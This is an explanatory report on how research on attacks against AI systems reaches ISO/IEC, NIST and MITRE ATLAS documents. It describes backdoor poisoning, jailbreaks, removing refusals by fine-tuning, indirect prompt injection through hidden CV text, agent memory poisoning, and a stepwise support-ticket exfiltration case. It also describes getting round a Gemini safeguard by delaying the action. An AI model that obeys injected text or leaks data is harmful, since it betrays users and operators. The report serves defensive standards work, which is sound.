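# How knowledge of attacks on AI systems enters security standards: the work of practitioners with ISO, NIST and MITRE

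## Attacks on AI systems and the bodies that write security standards

Adversarial machine learning (AML) is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. These systems learn their behaviour from data rather than following rules written by a programmer, and attackers exploit this. They feed a system misleading inputs, tamper with the data it learns from, or query it until it reveals information its owner meant to keep private. Researchers have described such attacks since the mid-2000s. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 11,354 papers on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

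Most organisations that buy or build AI systems work from security standards and related guides rather than research papers. The standards and guides set out what to protect, from whom and how. Research reaches the standards through a handful of public bodies, committees and volunteer communities, and through the practitioners who carry text between these groups.

### The main families of attack

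In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The standard example is a stop sign with small changes to its surface that make a car's vision model classify it as a speed-limit sign, though a driver still reads it correctly. Vassilev and colleagues also cite face recognition systems that misidentified people wearing glasses.

A poisoning attack happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the finished system misbehaves. Suppose a mail provider retrains its spam filter on messages users have sorted. A spammer with enough accounts can mark advertising as wanted mail, and the filter will learn to let it through. Researchers demonstrated poisoning attacks on spam filters as early as 2008. One variant, the backdoor, is harder to notice because the model works normally unless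 an input contains a pattern the attacker chose.

Model extraction means copying a model, or learning its parameters, by querying it. A rival could send a paid translation service a few million sentences and train a cheap imitation on the answers. Other attacks reveal information about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the model comes from a clinic that treats one disease, this can reveal a patient's diagnosis. In data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the content of the records.

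Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it, as when a customer tells a shop's chatbot to forget its rules and approve a refund. It is indirect when the model reads it in a document or web page. For example, a job applicant might hide a line from the recruiter by putting it in white text on a CV's white background, telling any AI screening tool to rank the applicant first. If the model can also send mail or change files, the attacker can use it to do those things too.

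### Why ordinary security standards leave a gap

Security practice developed around faults in code. In SQL injection, for example, a website passes a visitor's text to its database as part of a command. Once someone reports the fault, the developer rewrites the query so that the database treats the text only as data, and customers install the patch to remove the fault.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that language models allow no such repair. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes prompt injection as a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove. The risk remains because a model receives its instructions and the material it has to process as one run of text, and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's David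 C: "there is only ever 'next token'". He advised system owners to limit the damage that a successful injection can do, and to keep language models out of uses where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

An image classifier's mistake about the stop sign comes from millions of numbers set during training, rather than from a line of code. Retraining on altered signs prevents some attacks but not others. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that nobody has an equivalent proof for the machine-learning algorithms in wide use, and that some published results set limits on what common defences can achieve. Defenders therefore adopt measures that appear to work, but a new attack may defeat them. NIST (2026) has since announced a mathematical proof, built on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous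 monitoring and updating of AI systems.

Ordinary security measures still provide much of the protection AI systems need. A thief who copies a model file from a badly protected server needs no knowledge of machine learning. Rob van der Veer, a consultant who helps to write several of the documents in this field, divided controls into three groups in his slides *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024). The first contains conventional controls that organisations need only extend to new assets, such as training data and model files. The second contains familiar controls that need adapting, such as a cap on how many queries a user may send, which slows model extraction. The third contains measures that only a data scientist can apply, such as training a model on adversarial examples or detecting odd inputs while it runs. A general security standard helps organisations protect the model file,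 but offers little guidance on query caps and almost none on adversarial training.

### Who writes the documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its subcommittee SC 27 writes security standards, and its subcommittee SC 42 writes AI standards. The members are national bodies, one for each country, which appoint experts and vote.

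The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, publishes the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues. On 9 November 2026 it opened a new draft, by Hamin and four co-authors (2026), for comment until 18 December. The draft uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI", because US federal agencies have been instructed to use that term since September 2026. MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. The two organisations have worked together on this subject for years. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), an early NIST draft, had five authors, four of whom came from MITRE.

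In Europe, JTC 21, a joint AI committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, drafts the standards that support the EU's AI Act. ETSI, a third European standards organisation, which began in telecommunications, has issued baseline security requirements for AI as TS 104 223.

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community of software-security practitioners. Its AI Exchange is an open guide to AI threats and controls. The community publishes often. In June, Poireault (2026) reported in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework* that it had also introduced a framework organisations can use to compare their governance of AI agents with how far they have adopted them.

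### Documents and their authority

The output of these bodies ranges from papers that bind nobody to standards with a defined place in European law.

| Kind of document | Example | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Research paper | A study that demonstrates a new evasion attack | None beyond its evidence |
| Open community guide | OWASP AI Exchange | None; anyone may reuse the text |
| Knowledge base | MITRE ATLAS | None; a shared reference for security teams |
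| NIST publication | The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues | Voluntary, unless a rule or contract adopts it |
| ISO/IEC technical report | ISO/IEC TR 24028, on trustworthiness in AI | Information only |
| ISO/IEC guidance standard | ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI systems | International consensus on recommendations; no certification |
| Requirements standard | ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security | Auditors can certify conformity |
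| European harmonised standard | A JTC 21 standard for the AI Act, once the EU's Official Journal cites it | Following it gives a presumption of conformity with the law |

Under the drafting rules in the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2 (2021), even a requirements standard obliges nobody to follow it until a law or contract refers to it. NIST similarly states that its taxonomy has no "force or effect of law".

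In practice, the distinction between binding and voluntary guidance is less clear. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in the newsletter of KAN, a German body that works on workplace safety standards, warned standards committees about content that is not strictly binding. After an accident, a judge or contractual partner may still conclude that a company knew of such content and had to observe it. A voluntary guide to known attacks could acquire weight in the same way if a lawyer asks after a breach what the operator could have read beforehand.

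Access to the documents also differs. NIST's reports are free, and van der Veer said the AI Exchange has no copyright and can be used without attribution. DIN, the German national standards body, listed the final draft of ISO/IEC 27090, ISO/IEC (2026), from 233.60 euros.

### "Shall" and "should"

In the ISO/IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that anyone claiming conformity has to meet. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. An auditor can certify against a standard that sets requirements, but not against one that only makes recommendations. "May" marks permission, and drafters keep "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature.

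"The provider should test the model against evasion attacks" is guidance, so a company can skip the test without breaching the standard. If "should" were "shall", a company that skipped the test could not claim conformity.

Changing the verb is harder than it looks, because the rules allow only requirements that someone can verify. They ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong" and bar drafters from specifying a product's reliability or stability when no known test can confirm the claim in a reasonably short time. For AML, this means a committee cannot write that a model shall resist evasion attacks unless a test can establish that it does, and current research gives little hope of a general test. The committee can require a provider to run named tests, record the results and act on them, but a model may pass them all and still fail against an attack that nobody had thought of. The rules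 also usually favour tests on the finished product over requirements on how the manufacturer makes it. The verifiability rule probably helps explain why much of the early international work on attacks has taken the form of guidance.

Technical reports cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. When a subject is still developing, a committee can also publish a technical specification, which can include requirements but needs less agreement than a full standard. Another option is a publicly available specification, which meets an urgent market need and may adopt a text from an outside organisation.

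### From proposal to publication

A full international standard goes through stages that ISO numbers from 10 to 60. The current Directives, Part 1, set out the procedure (ISO/IEC, 2026). A committee may begin with a preliminary item if a technology is not yet ready for a standard, but the item lapses automatically if no proposal follows within 24 months.

At the proposal stage (10), national bodies normally have twelve weeks to vote. The project needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must promise experts. Those experts write a working draft in the preparatory stage (20). In the committee stage (30), which a committee may skip, national bodies have eight to sixteen weeks to comment on the draft. Rounds of comment continue until the chair judges that there is consensus, which means general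 agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. Objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

At the enquiry stage (40), all national bodies have twelve weeks to vote on the draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes favour it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. If the committee then wants technical changes, it normally prepares a final draft, which goes to the approval stage (50), a six-week vote with the same thresholds. Nobody may make technical changes after that, and publication (60) follows within six weeks. A project that has not reached approval after 36 months lapses, though the committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

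ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years to develop. A working group of SC 27 began it in 2022, according to the reference page *ISO/IEC 27090* by the company IsecT. ChatGPT was released late that year. Germany's public consultation on the enquiry draft, ISO/IEC (2025), ran until 9 July 2025, and the project record of ISO/IEC (2025) shows that the enquiry vote closed the next day. The project record of ISO/IEC (2026) shows that the final draft was registered on 12 March 2026, and the catalogue entry of ISO/IEC (2026) gives 14 October 2026 as the publication date.

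### What it means for two documents to align

Standards writers call two documents "aligned" when they use compatible terms, even if the wording differs, when readers can match the threats in one to those in the other, and when their controls do not contradict each other. In AI research, "alignment" usually means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported that the NCSC's steps against prompt injection are aligned with ETSI's TS 104 223. Following one should therefore not put an organisation in conflict with the other.

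Differences in terminology are easier to handle than differences in classification. Vassilev and colleagues call one attack "model extraction", van der Veer calls it "model theft" through use, and IsecT's summary of ISO/IEC 27090 calls it "model stealing". An engineer will recognise these as the same attack. But Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a privacy attack, while van der Veer classifies it as a threat to intellectual property. A company that assigns privacy risks to one department and trade secrets to another could therefore assign the same attack to both.

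## NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning

NIST has been working since 2019 on a shared vocabulary for attacks, so that developers, auditors and standards committees mean the same thing by a term such as "model extraction". It has published two finished editions of its taxonomy and is taking comments on a draft of the next.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2026 draft

In the first draft, Tabassi and colleagues organised the subject into attacks, defences and consequences, and added an alphabetical glossary. The comment period closed in January 2020. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that released the draft, said on its web page *artificial intelligence adversarial machine learning* that it was reviewing the comments. NIST never published a final version, and in March 2023 it replaced the draft with a new one by Alina Oprea of Northeastern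 University and Apostol Vassilev of NIST. MITRE's researchers, who had co-written the first draft, were not among the new authors.

Two employees of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, joined Oprea and Vassilev as authors for the January 2024 edition. The edition divides AI systems into predictive systems, which assign a label or a number, as a spam filter does, and generative systems, which produce text, images or other content. It covers direct and indirect prompt injection, as well as attacks through the suppliers of data and models.

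The next edition came out in March 2025, fourteen months later. NIST said it had restructured the part on generative AI to reflect the latest technology and how businesses were using it. Vassilev and colleagues also put a numbered index at the front and added sections on real-world attacks, benchmarks and AI agents. They dropped a section on deserialisation, a flaw that lets a model file run hidden code when someone loads it. This is an ordinary software fault, and they leave attacks on such faults to conventional security taxonomies.

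An agent is software that prompts a language model, carries out the action the model picks, and puts the result into the next prompt. NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers agents in two paragraphs. According to it, agents inherit the weaknesses of the language models inside them, with the added danger that a hijacked agent can run code or send data out, and research on agent security was still at an early stage. By January 2026 NIST was asking the public for information on how to secure agents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) cited the 2025 taxonomy as a resource on adversarial machine learning "generally".

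The draft that NIST published on 9 November 2026 is mainly about agents. NIST (2026) announced two indexes, one for attacks on "SI" systems, the new federal term for AI, and another for attacks on agents. Until then, anyone citing the hijacking of an agent had to combine entries that did not mention agents, such as "indirect prompt injection" and "compromising connected resources". NIST has also moved the taxonomy from its AI 100-2 series to its Special Publications, as SP 2400-102. According to the draft's abstract, the taxonomy still classifies attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

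### The authors

Six people wrote the 2025 edition and contributed equally. Vassilev works in NIST's Computer Security Division and Oprea at Northeastern. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson worked at Cisco, which had bought their previous employer, Robust Intelligence. Xander Davies came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Maia Hamin from its American counterpart, then part of NIST. The 2026 draft no longer lists Anderson, and it lists Hamin under NIST itself and Fordyce under ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices.

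Most practitioners who influence a public document do so by sending comments, but here they were named as authors from 2024 on, which probably influenced the content of the 2025 edition. A new section in that edition covers real evasion attacks. It includes a study by Giovanni Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues of a commercial product that detects phishing pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the product had marked as uncertain and passed to human analysts. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used the mathematical optimisation common in the academic literature on evasion.

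Vassilev and colleagues add cases from other fields, in which attackers used simpler methods than someone who knew only the research papers would expect. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks with masks or videos of other people. Attackers also sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter.

A small group of authors can also work quickly. The two finished editions came out fourteen months apart, whereas ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years. But nobody outside NIST votes on the text. The agency calls its guides "consensus-created", and the authors consulted experts and took public comments, but they and NIST's editorial board decide what goes in. Authors employed by a security company also have a commercial interest in which attacks customers worry about. Nothing in the text suggests that this interest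 distorted the taxonomy. Public comment offers some protection, though less than a committee that includes both competitors and customers.

### A backdoor classified along five dimensions

Suppose an office building uses face recognition to open its doors. An attacker adds photographs of various people wearing the same unusual earrings to the data that will train the system, and labels each one with the finance director's name. The model learns to connect the earrings with the director. It still recognises the rest of the staff, so ordinary tests don't reveal the attack. After launch, anyone who wears the earrings can enter as the director. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who poisoned face recognition systems with triggers of this kind, including sunglasses and earrings.

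The taxonomy first divides attacks by the type of system they target. Matching a face to a name is a prediction, so this attack belongs in the predictive half.

NIST's taxonomy divides the machine learning life cycle into two stages, training and deployment. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion and most privacy attacks happen during deployment. A backdoor counts as a training-time attack because the attacker plants it then, but it has no effect until the model receives an input containing the trigger, such as a person wearing particular earrings. According to the taxonomy, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model.

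The attacker's goal can be a breakdown of availability, a violation of integrity or a compromise of privacy. An availability attack keeps other people from using the system. An integrity attack makes the system give the output the attacker wants. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the people in the training data or about the model. The earrings are an integrity attack, since the doors work normally for everyone else. If the attacker had scrambled thousands of labels so that the system recognised nobody, it would have been an availability attack. Attacks on generative systems can have a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting round the owner's limits on the output.

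Next comes capability, or what the attacker is able to control. The authors list six capabilities for predictive systems:

- control of part of the training data
- control of the model's parameters
- control of the inputs to the finished model
- control of the source code
- access to the model through queries
- "label limit", which concerns whether the attacker can set the labels on training examples

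The attacker in our example controls the training photographs, their labels and what the camera sees at the door. In a clean-label backdoor, somebody else assigns the labels, but the attacker can still submit genuine photographs of the finance director wearing the earrings and hope that the model learns to associate the earrings with the director. This attack usually takes more poisoned examples, but it is more realistic because many organisations label data themselves. An attacker who controls the training code needs no photographs at all, which is a risk for companies that outsource their training.

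The shorter list for generative systems covers training data, the model, queries and one new item, "resource control". An attacker with resource control can change a document or web page that the model will read, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.

The last dimension is knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the settings of the model. For evasion, this turns the attack into an optimisation problem. Given an image *x* and a wrong label *t*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *r* that makes the model *f* answer *t*:

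minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *t*

A white-box attacker has the model and can calculate which pixels to alter and by how much. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, yet recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Black-box attackers can also train a substitute model, attack that, and try the result on the real target, since different models often make the same mistakes. Gray-box attackers know more than black-box attackers but less than white-box ones. The person with the earrings is probably a gray-box attacker, because they have never seen the model's parameters but know part of the training data, having supplied it.

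The classification does not depend on the type of data. A speech recognition backdoor triggered by a faint sound would get the same description as the earrings example.

A backdoor in a language model works on the same principle, but the attacker has more places to plant it. Developers collect text from across the internet, and some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain that has come up for sale and replace the page with their own text. Attackers can also plant backdoors during later stages of training, when people write example answers or rate the model's replies. The trigger might be a phrase. The taxonomy places the same technique under different goals depending on how the attacker uses it. The goal is integrity if the trigger leads a coding assistant to suggest insecure code, and misuse if it switches off the model's refusals.

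### The index and its identifiers

The 2025 edition gives each attack an identifier that starts with NISTAML. The earrings are a case of NISTAML.023, "backdoor poisoning". The index sorts the entries mainly by the attacker's goal:

| Heading | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011; clean-label poisoning .012; data poisoning .013; energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018 |
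| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012; clean-label backdoor .021; evasion .022; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; black-box evasion .025; model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; misaligned outputs .027 |
| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031; reconstruction .032; membership inference .033; property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; membership inference .033; prompt extraction .035; leaks from user interactions .036; training data attacks .037; data extraction .038; compromising connected resources .039 |
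| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make the model use as much time or power as possible. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer for a few chosen inputs, without a trigger. Property inference reveals something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from one ethnic group.

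According to Vassilev's slides, the index lets other documents refer to a single attack, helps companies build products that check compliance, and prepares for an interface through which software could look up the taxonomy. Cisco, the employer of two of the authors, also wrote that the index made it easier for outside documents to cite techniques. For instance, a contract could require a supplier to test a model against NISTAML.023, so that the supplier could not claim it took "backdoor" to mean a hidden password in the software.

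NIST's classification is meant to inform other standards and guides by establishing a common language, a purpose NIST has stated in almost the same words since 2019. A standards committee can borrow the definition of a poisoning attack, for example, and spend its meetings on what to do about such attacks.

The numbering still has faults. Model poisoning has three numbers, one for each heading it appears under, while data poisoning has one number whether the goal is availability or integrity. The text uses the identifiers .016 and .017 for two kinds of availability attack through indirect prompt injection, but neither is in the index. NIST's planning notes for the edition, dated June 2025, also record an error on the index's first page. Small errors like these matter more in an index than in prose because people will copy the numbers into contracts and databases.

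### How far the known defences go

Vassilev and colleagues describe the defences against each family of attack and then the weaknesses of those defences. They say bluntly that researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion that later researchers broke. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Florian Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences by designing a separate attack for each.

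Three approaches have held up better. In adversarial training, developers generate attacks while training the model and teach it to respond to them correctly. This takes a lot of computing time and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes, but only for some inputs. Formal verification proves that no small change to an input can alter the answer, but it is difficult to apply to large networks and supports only some of the operations they use.

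Backdoors like the one triggered by earrings are hard to find. A developer can search the training set for photographs that look out of place, but this works best when the attacker has poisoned a large share of the set. Another method tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model, but it assumes that the trigger always appears in the same position, and earrings move with the head. A third method trains a second model to recognise backdoored ones, which can require training thousands of models as examples.

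Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. If the finance director really wore those earrings every day, they would be a legitimate feature for the model to learn. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues described backdoors that are provably undetectable, though Vassilev and colleagues leave open whether these would work in practice.

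Privacy is the area with the strongest guarantee. Differential privacy limits how much the output of a computation can depend on any one person's record. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in a single record. An algorithm *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

If ε and δ are close to zero, the result looks nearly the same with or without the person's record, and an attacker learns almost nothing about whether they were in the data. But stronger protection reduces accuracy, and in practice people choose a large ε. The 2020 US census used an ε of 19.61. Since e^19.61 is about 330 million, the formula on its own permits an outcome to be 330 million times as likely with a given record as without it. The actual leakage is probably far smaller, because the analysis assumes the worst case. The NIST report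 therefore recommends that developers also measure the leakage, for example by planting artificial records and checking whether they show up in the output. Differential privacy does not protect the model itself from extraction. Limiting queries makes extraction harder, but a determined attacker with enough money can get round the limits.

Language models are the hardest to defend. The NIST report cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will bring the behaviour out. Training that only makes the behaviour rarer therefore leaves the model open to attack. Filters for bad outputs are often language models themselves, so they may fail on the same inputs. The report suggests designing the rest of the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. For example, a company could let one model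 read incoming email and give a different one permission to send email. A 2026 proof that NIST offers as support for continuous monitoring supports the same conclusion.

A shortage of reliable benchmarks also makes it harder to turn this knowledge into requirements. Papers on defences use different assumptions and methods, so a standards committee often cannot compare their results.

### Attacks that fit two classes, or none

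Some of the overlap in the taxonomy is deliberate. It lists an attack more than once when the attack can serve more than one goal, and indirect prompt injection appears under three. In one demonstration, hidden text instructed a chatbot to coax the user into giving their name and then pass it to the attacker. The taxonomy describes this as a blend of an integrity attack and a privacy attack. Such overlap makes incidents awkward to log, because the defender sees what the system did but has to guess the attacker's goal. Two companies could record the same attack under different headings.

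It can also be hard to classify a system as predictive or generative. A shop might use a language model, which is generative, for the predictive task of sorting customer reviews into positive and negative. If a seller adds odd phrases to a bad review until the model labels it positive, the attack looks like evasion. If the seller adds "classify this review as positive", it looks like prompt injection. Both attacks harm the shop in the same way, but the generative half of the index has no entry for evasion.

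Prompt injection and jailbreaking are hard to separate. The 2025 edition of NIST's classification defines a jailbreak as a direct prompt meant to get round restrictions on the output. It defines a direct prompt injection as a direct prompt that the system adds to more trusted instructions, such as those of the application's designer. The first definition depends on the attacker's purpose and the second on how the application handles the text, and many attacks therefore meet both. The index uses "prompt injection" for the whole group, and the edition also lists jailbreaking as a technique within indirect injection.

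Cisco had this problem with its own taxonomy, which at first treated the two as separate objectives and later merged them. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* says that five researchers classifying the hardest cases would probably give different answers. This is an impression from practice, not an experimental result, but the NIST definitions would not settle such cases either.

A few attacks have no proper place in the index. It lists "supply chain" alongside availability and privacy, although supply chain is a route of attack rather than a goal. Fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone briefly retrains a model to remove its refusals, is in the text but has no identifier. The text also covers backdoors that act as jailbreaks, but the index does not list backdoors under misuse. The text describes how researchers extracted part of a commercial language model through queries, yet model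 extraction appears only in the predictive half of the index. NIST could fill all of these gaps by adding rows to the table. The overlaps are harder to remove because goals, techniques and routes do not correspond one to one, and any single list has to be organized primarily by one of them.

Vassilev and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy is complete. They offer their terms as a starting point, and NIST describes the taxonomy as covering the most widely studied and effective attacks, so a new attack has to attract attention before it gets an entry. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites this incompleteness in arguing for a separate framework. The report came out nine months after the NIST edition that two Cisco employees had helped to write. Cisco's framework also covers harmful content, and the company has since added a section on agents that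 overstep their authority. These additions are reasonable, but security teams now have one more set of terms to translate.

### What NIST left out on purpose

The taxonomy leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept for each use. It deliberately omits guidance on how a company should decide whether to deploy a system that it cannot fully protect. It does not estimate how likely each attack is. It also excludes unintended failures, such as an inaccurate model, and conventional attacks on the computers that run the model. A hospital could use the taxonomy to understand membership inference, but would need other guidance on dealing with a stolen administrator's password.

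The document also contains no requirements or test of conformity. In his slides Vassilev calls it "the standard" and looks forward to products that check compliance, but somebody else would first have to write a rule for those products to check against. For the face recognition system, the rule would need to say which triggers to try, how many poisoned photographs to assume, and how often the door may open for the wrong person before the system fails the test. The people writing the rule could use NISTAML.023 to name the attack, but they would have to make all three decisions themselves.

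## MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacker behaviour

MITRE records what attackers have done so far in ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, a public online catalogue. This evidence helps people decide which attacks a system must withstand. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by properties such as the attacker's goal and knowledge, while MITRE breaks each attack in ATLAS into the steps the attacker took and names each one, so that security teams can look for the same steps in their own systems.

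### Tactics, techniques and case studies

A tactic is the attacker's purpose in one step of an attack, such as keeping access to a system after a restart. A technique is the method used to achieve it, such as planting false memories in an AI agent. A case study describes one attack and assigns a tactic and a technique to each step. MITRE also lists mitigations, its word for controls.

The earrings backdoor falls under a single entry in NIST's index, but an analyst using ATLAS would split it into steps. Reading what the supplier's engineers have published about their model is reconnaissance, and poisoning the photographs is "AI attack staging". NIST's index has no entry for the first step because reading a paper is not an attack.

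MITRE took this structure from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. The notes to the first version, MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, explain that the main readers would be security analysts, who already knew ATT&CK. In its July 2026 release, MITRE (2026) links 14 of the 16 tactics to counterparts in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. "AI model access" covers every way of reaching a model, from a public query interface to the place where a camera collects its data. "AI attack staging" covers preparations such as training a substitute model.

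Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, defined in MITRE's *Updates* (2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in a research setting. A "demonstrated" technique has worked against a realistic system, for example in a red team exercise (an authorised mock attack). A "realized" technique is one that a real attacker has used in an incident. Collecting models and datasets that a target has made public is "realized", while searching journals for a target's methods is only "feasible". A security team with a small budget can filter the catalogue for realized techniques and start with those.

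### From the threat matrix of 2020 to monthly releases

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released on 22 October 2020. Microsoft (2020) said it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine-learning systems over the previous four years. Eleven other organisations contributed to the Matrix. Two Six Labs, one of the eleven, listed Airbus, Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Cardiff University and the University of Toronto among the others.

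McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and several others joined for the second version in spring 2021, when the group adopted the name ATLAS. Christina Liaghati of MITRE said the matrix "needed a stronger name" if more people were to use it. The website opened that June, and its release notes give the entry counts at launch (MITRE, 2021).

| Entries | June 2021 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
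| Tactics | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Techniques and sub-techniques | 47 | 112 | 178 |
| Mitigations | – | 26 | 37 |
| Case studies | 13 | 33 | 68 |

The figure of 178 comes from EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, whose other counts match the July release. EC-Council describes all 178 as techniques, but the total probably includes sub-techniques, which are narrower variants of a technique. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so the counts keep changing.

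Much of the recent growth in ATLAS concerns AI agents. In September 2025, MITRE added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them for attacks on agents. It developed them with Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. They cover most stages of an intrusion. An attacker can find out what tools an agent has, which documents it can search and what triggers it. The attacker can then steal passwords from the agent's configuration, or poison its memory in a way that affects later conversations. Finally, the attacker can make the agent send data out with its own tools, for instance by email.

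In October 2025 MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, lateral movement, in which an attacker moves from one compromised system to others. It warned that agents are valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. The first update of 2026 added a technique in which attackers hide their own traffic behind an AI service's programming interface. Zenity says it helped shape this addition. NIST's draft index of attacks on agents did not appear until that November.

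### How an attack gets into the catalogue

In 2020 anyone could email MITRE a summary of an attack, mapped to the matrix. Under MITRE's early instructions, the attack had to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a commercial machine-learning system in production. The submitter also needed permission to share the information, or had to have published it already. Microsoft and MITRE vetted the first set of entries.

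MITRE has since accepted attacks on systems that were not in commercial use. In one case study, Zenity's researchers attacked a customer service agent they had built themselves and modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. The "feasible" level also covers techniques with no evidence from outside a laboratory. This helps defenders prepare for attacks that nobody has yet used, but it means a technique's presence in ATLAS is a poor guide to how often it occurs.

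Much of the recent work has gone through MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, where MITRE engineers do research with member companies. The center's Secure AI project began in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 members for the phase that ended in April, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Siemens and five banks. The project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. It also created new forms and procedures for outsiders to propose entries or changes to existing ones.

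MITRE decides what to publish without a vote by national bodies, so it can move quickly. On 3 February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer showed how a web page could take over OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and MITRE added a case study to its data three days later. Other entries took years. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and Anderson's team studied date from 2022, but MITRE added them only in September 2025.

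Contributors also gain publicity. Trend Micro, a security company, announced its accepted case study alongside its own risk management product and called the contribution "both rare and highly impactful", because MITRE had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. The research behind it had found more than 8,000 misconfigured private stores of software on the open internet, containing more than 1,000 AI models. About 70% of the stores let outsiders change the contents. But a company that sells protection for cloud systems has more reason to look for weaknesses there than elsewhere.

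### One attack, step by step

In June 2025 researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed how an outsider could use a support ticket to read other people's tickets. Their target was Jira Service Management, support software made by Atlassian. Atlassian had connected it to language models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of giving models access to outside tools. In its case study, MITRE assigns the steps of the attack to seven tactics.

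| Tactic | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | The researchers studied Atlassian's AI tools and looked for organisations with public support portals. |
| Resource development | They wrote a request that contained instructions for a language model. |
| Initial access | They submitted it through the public portal as an ordinary ticket. |
| Execution | A support engineer asked an AI model to help with the ticket, and the model followed the instructions. |
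| Privilege escalation | The model used tools that were open to the engineer but not to outsiders. |
| Collection | The tools fetched the details of other tickets. |
| Exfiltration | The model posted the details as a reply to the first ticket, where the researchers could read them. |

All seven tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK. The researchers needed neither access to the model's parameters nor a substitute model, and a security analyst with no training in machine learning could follow the whole attack. NIST's taxonomy would class it as indirect prompt injection, which is accurate, but the company could not learn from that label where to intervene.

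With the steps laid out, a company can compare possible controls. One of MITRE's mitigations is to give an agent no permissions that its user lacks. This would not have helped here, because the engineer was entitled to read the other tickets. Another is to stop an agent from using tools automatically once text from an untrusted source has entered the conversation. That would have stopped the attack at privilege escalation, though the engineer would have had to approve more actions by hand. In a different case study, however, a researcher got around a similar restriction in Google's Gemini by having the model wait for the user's next message before it acted.

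### Incidents and exercises

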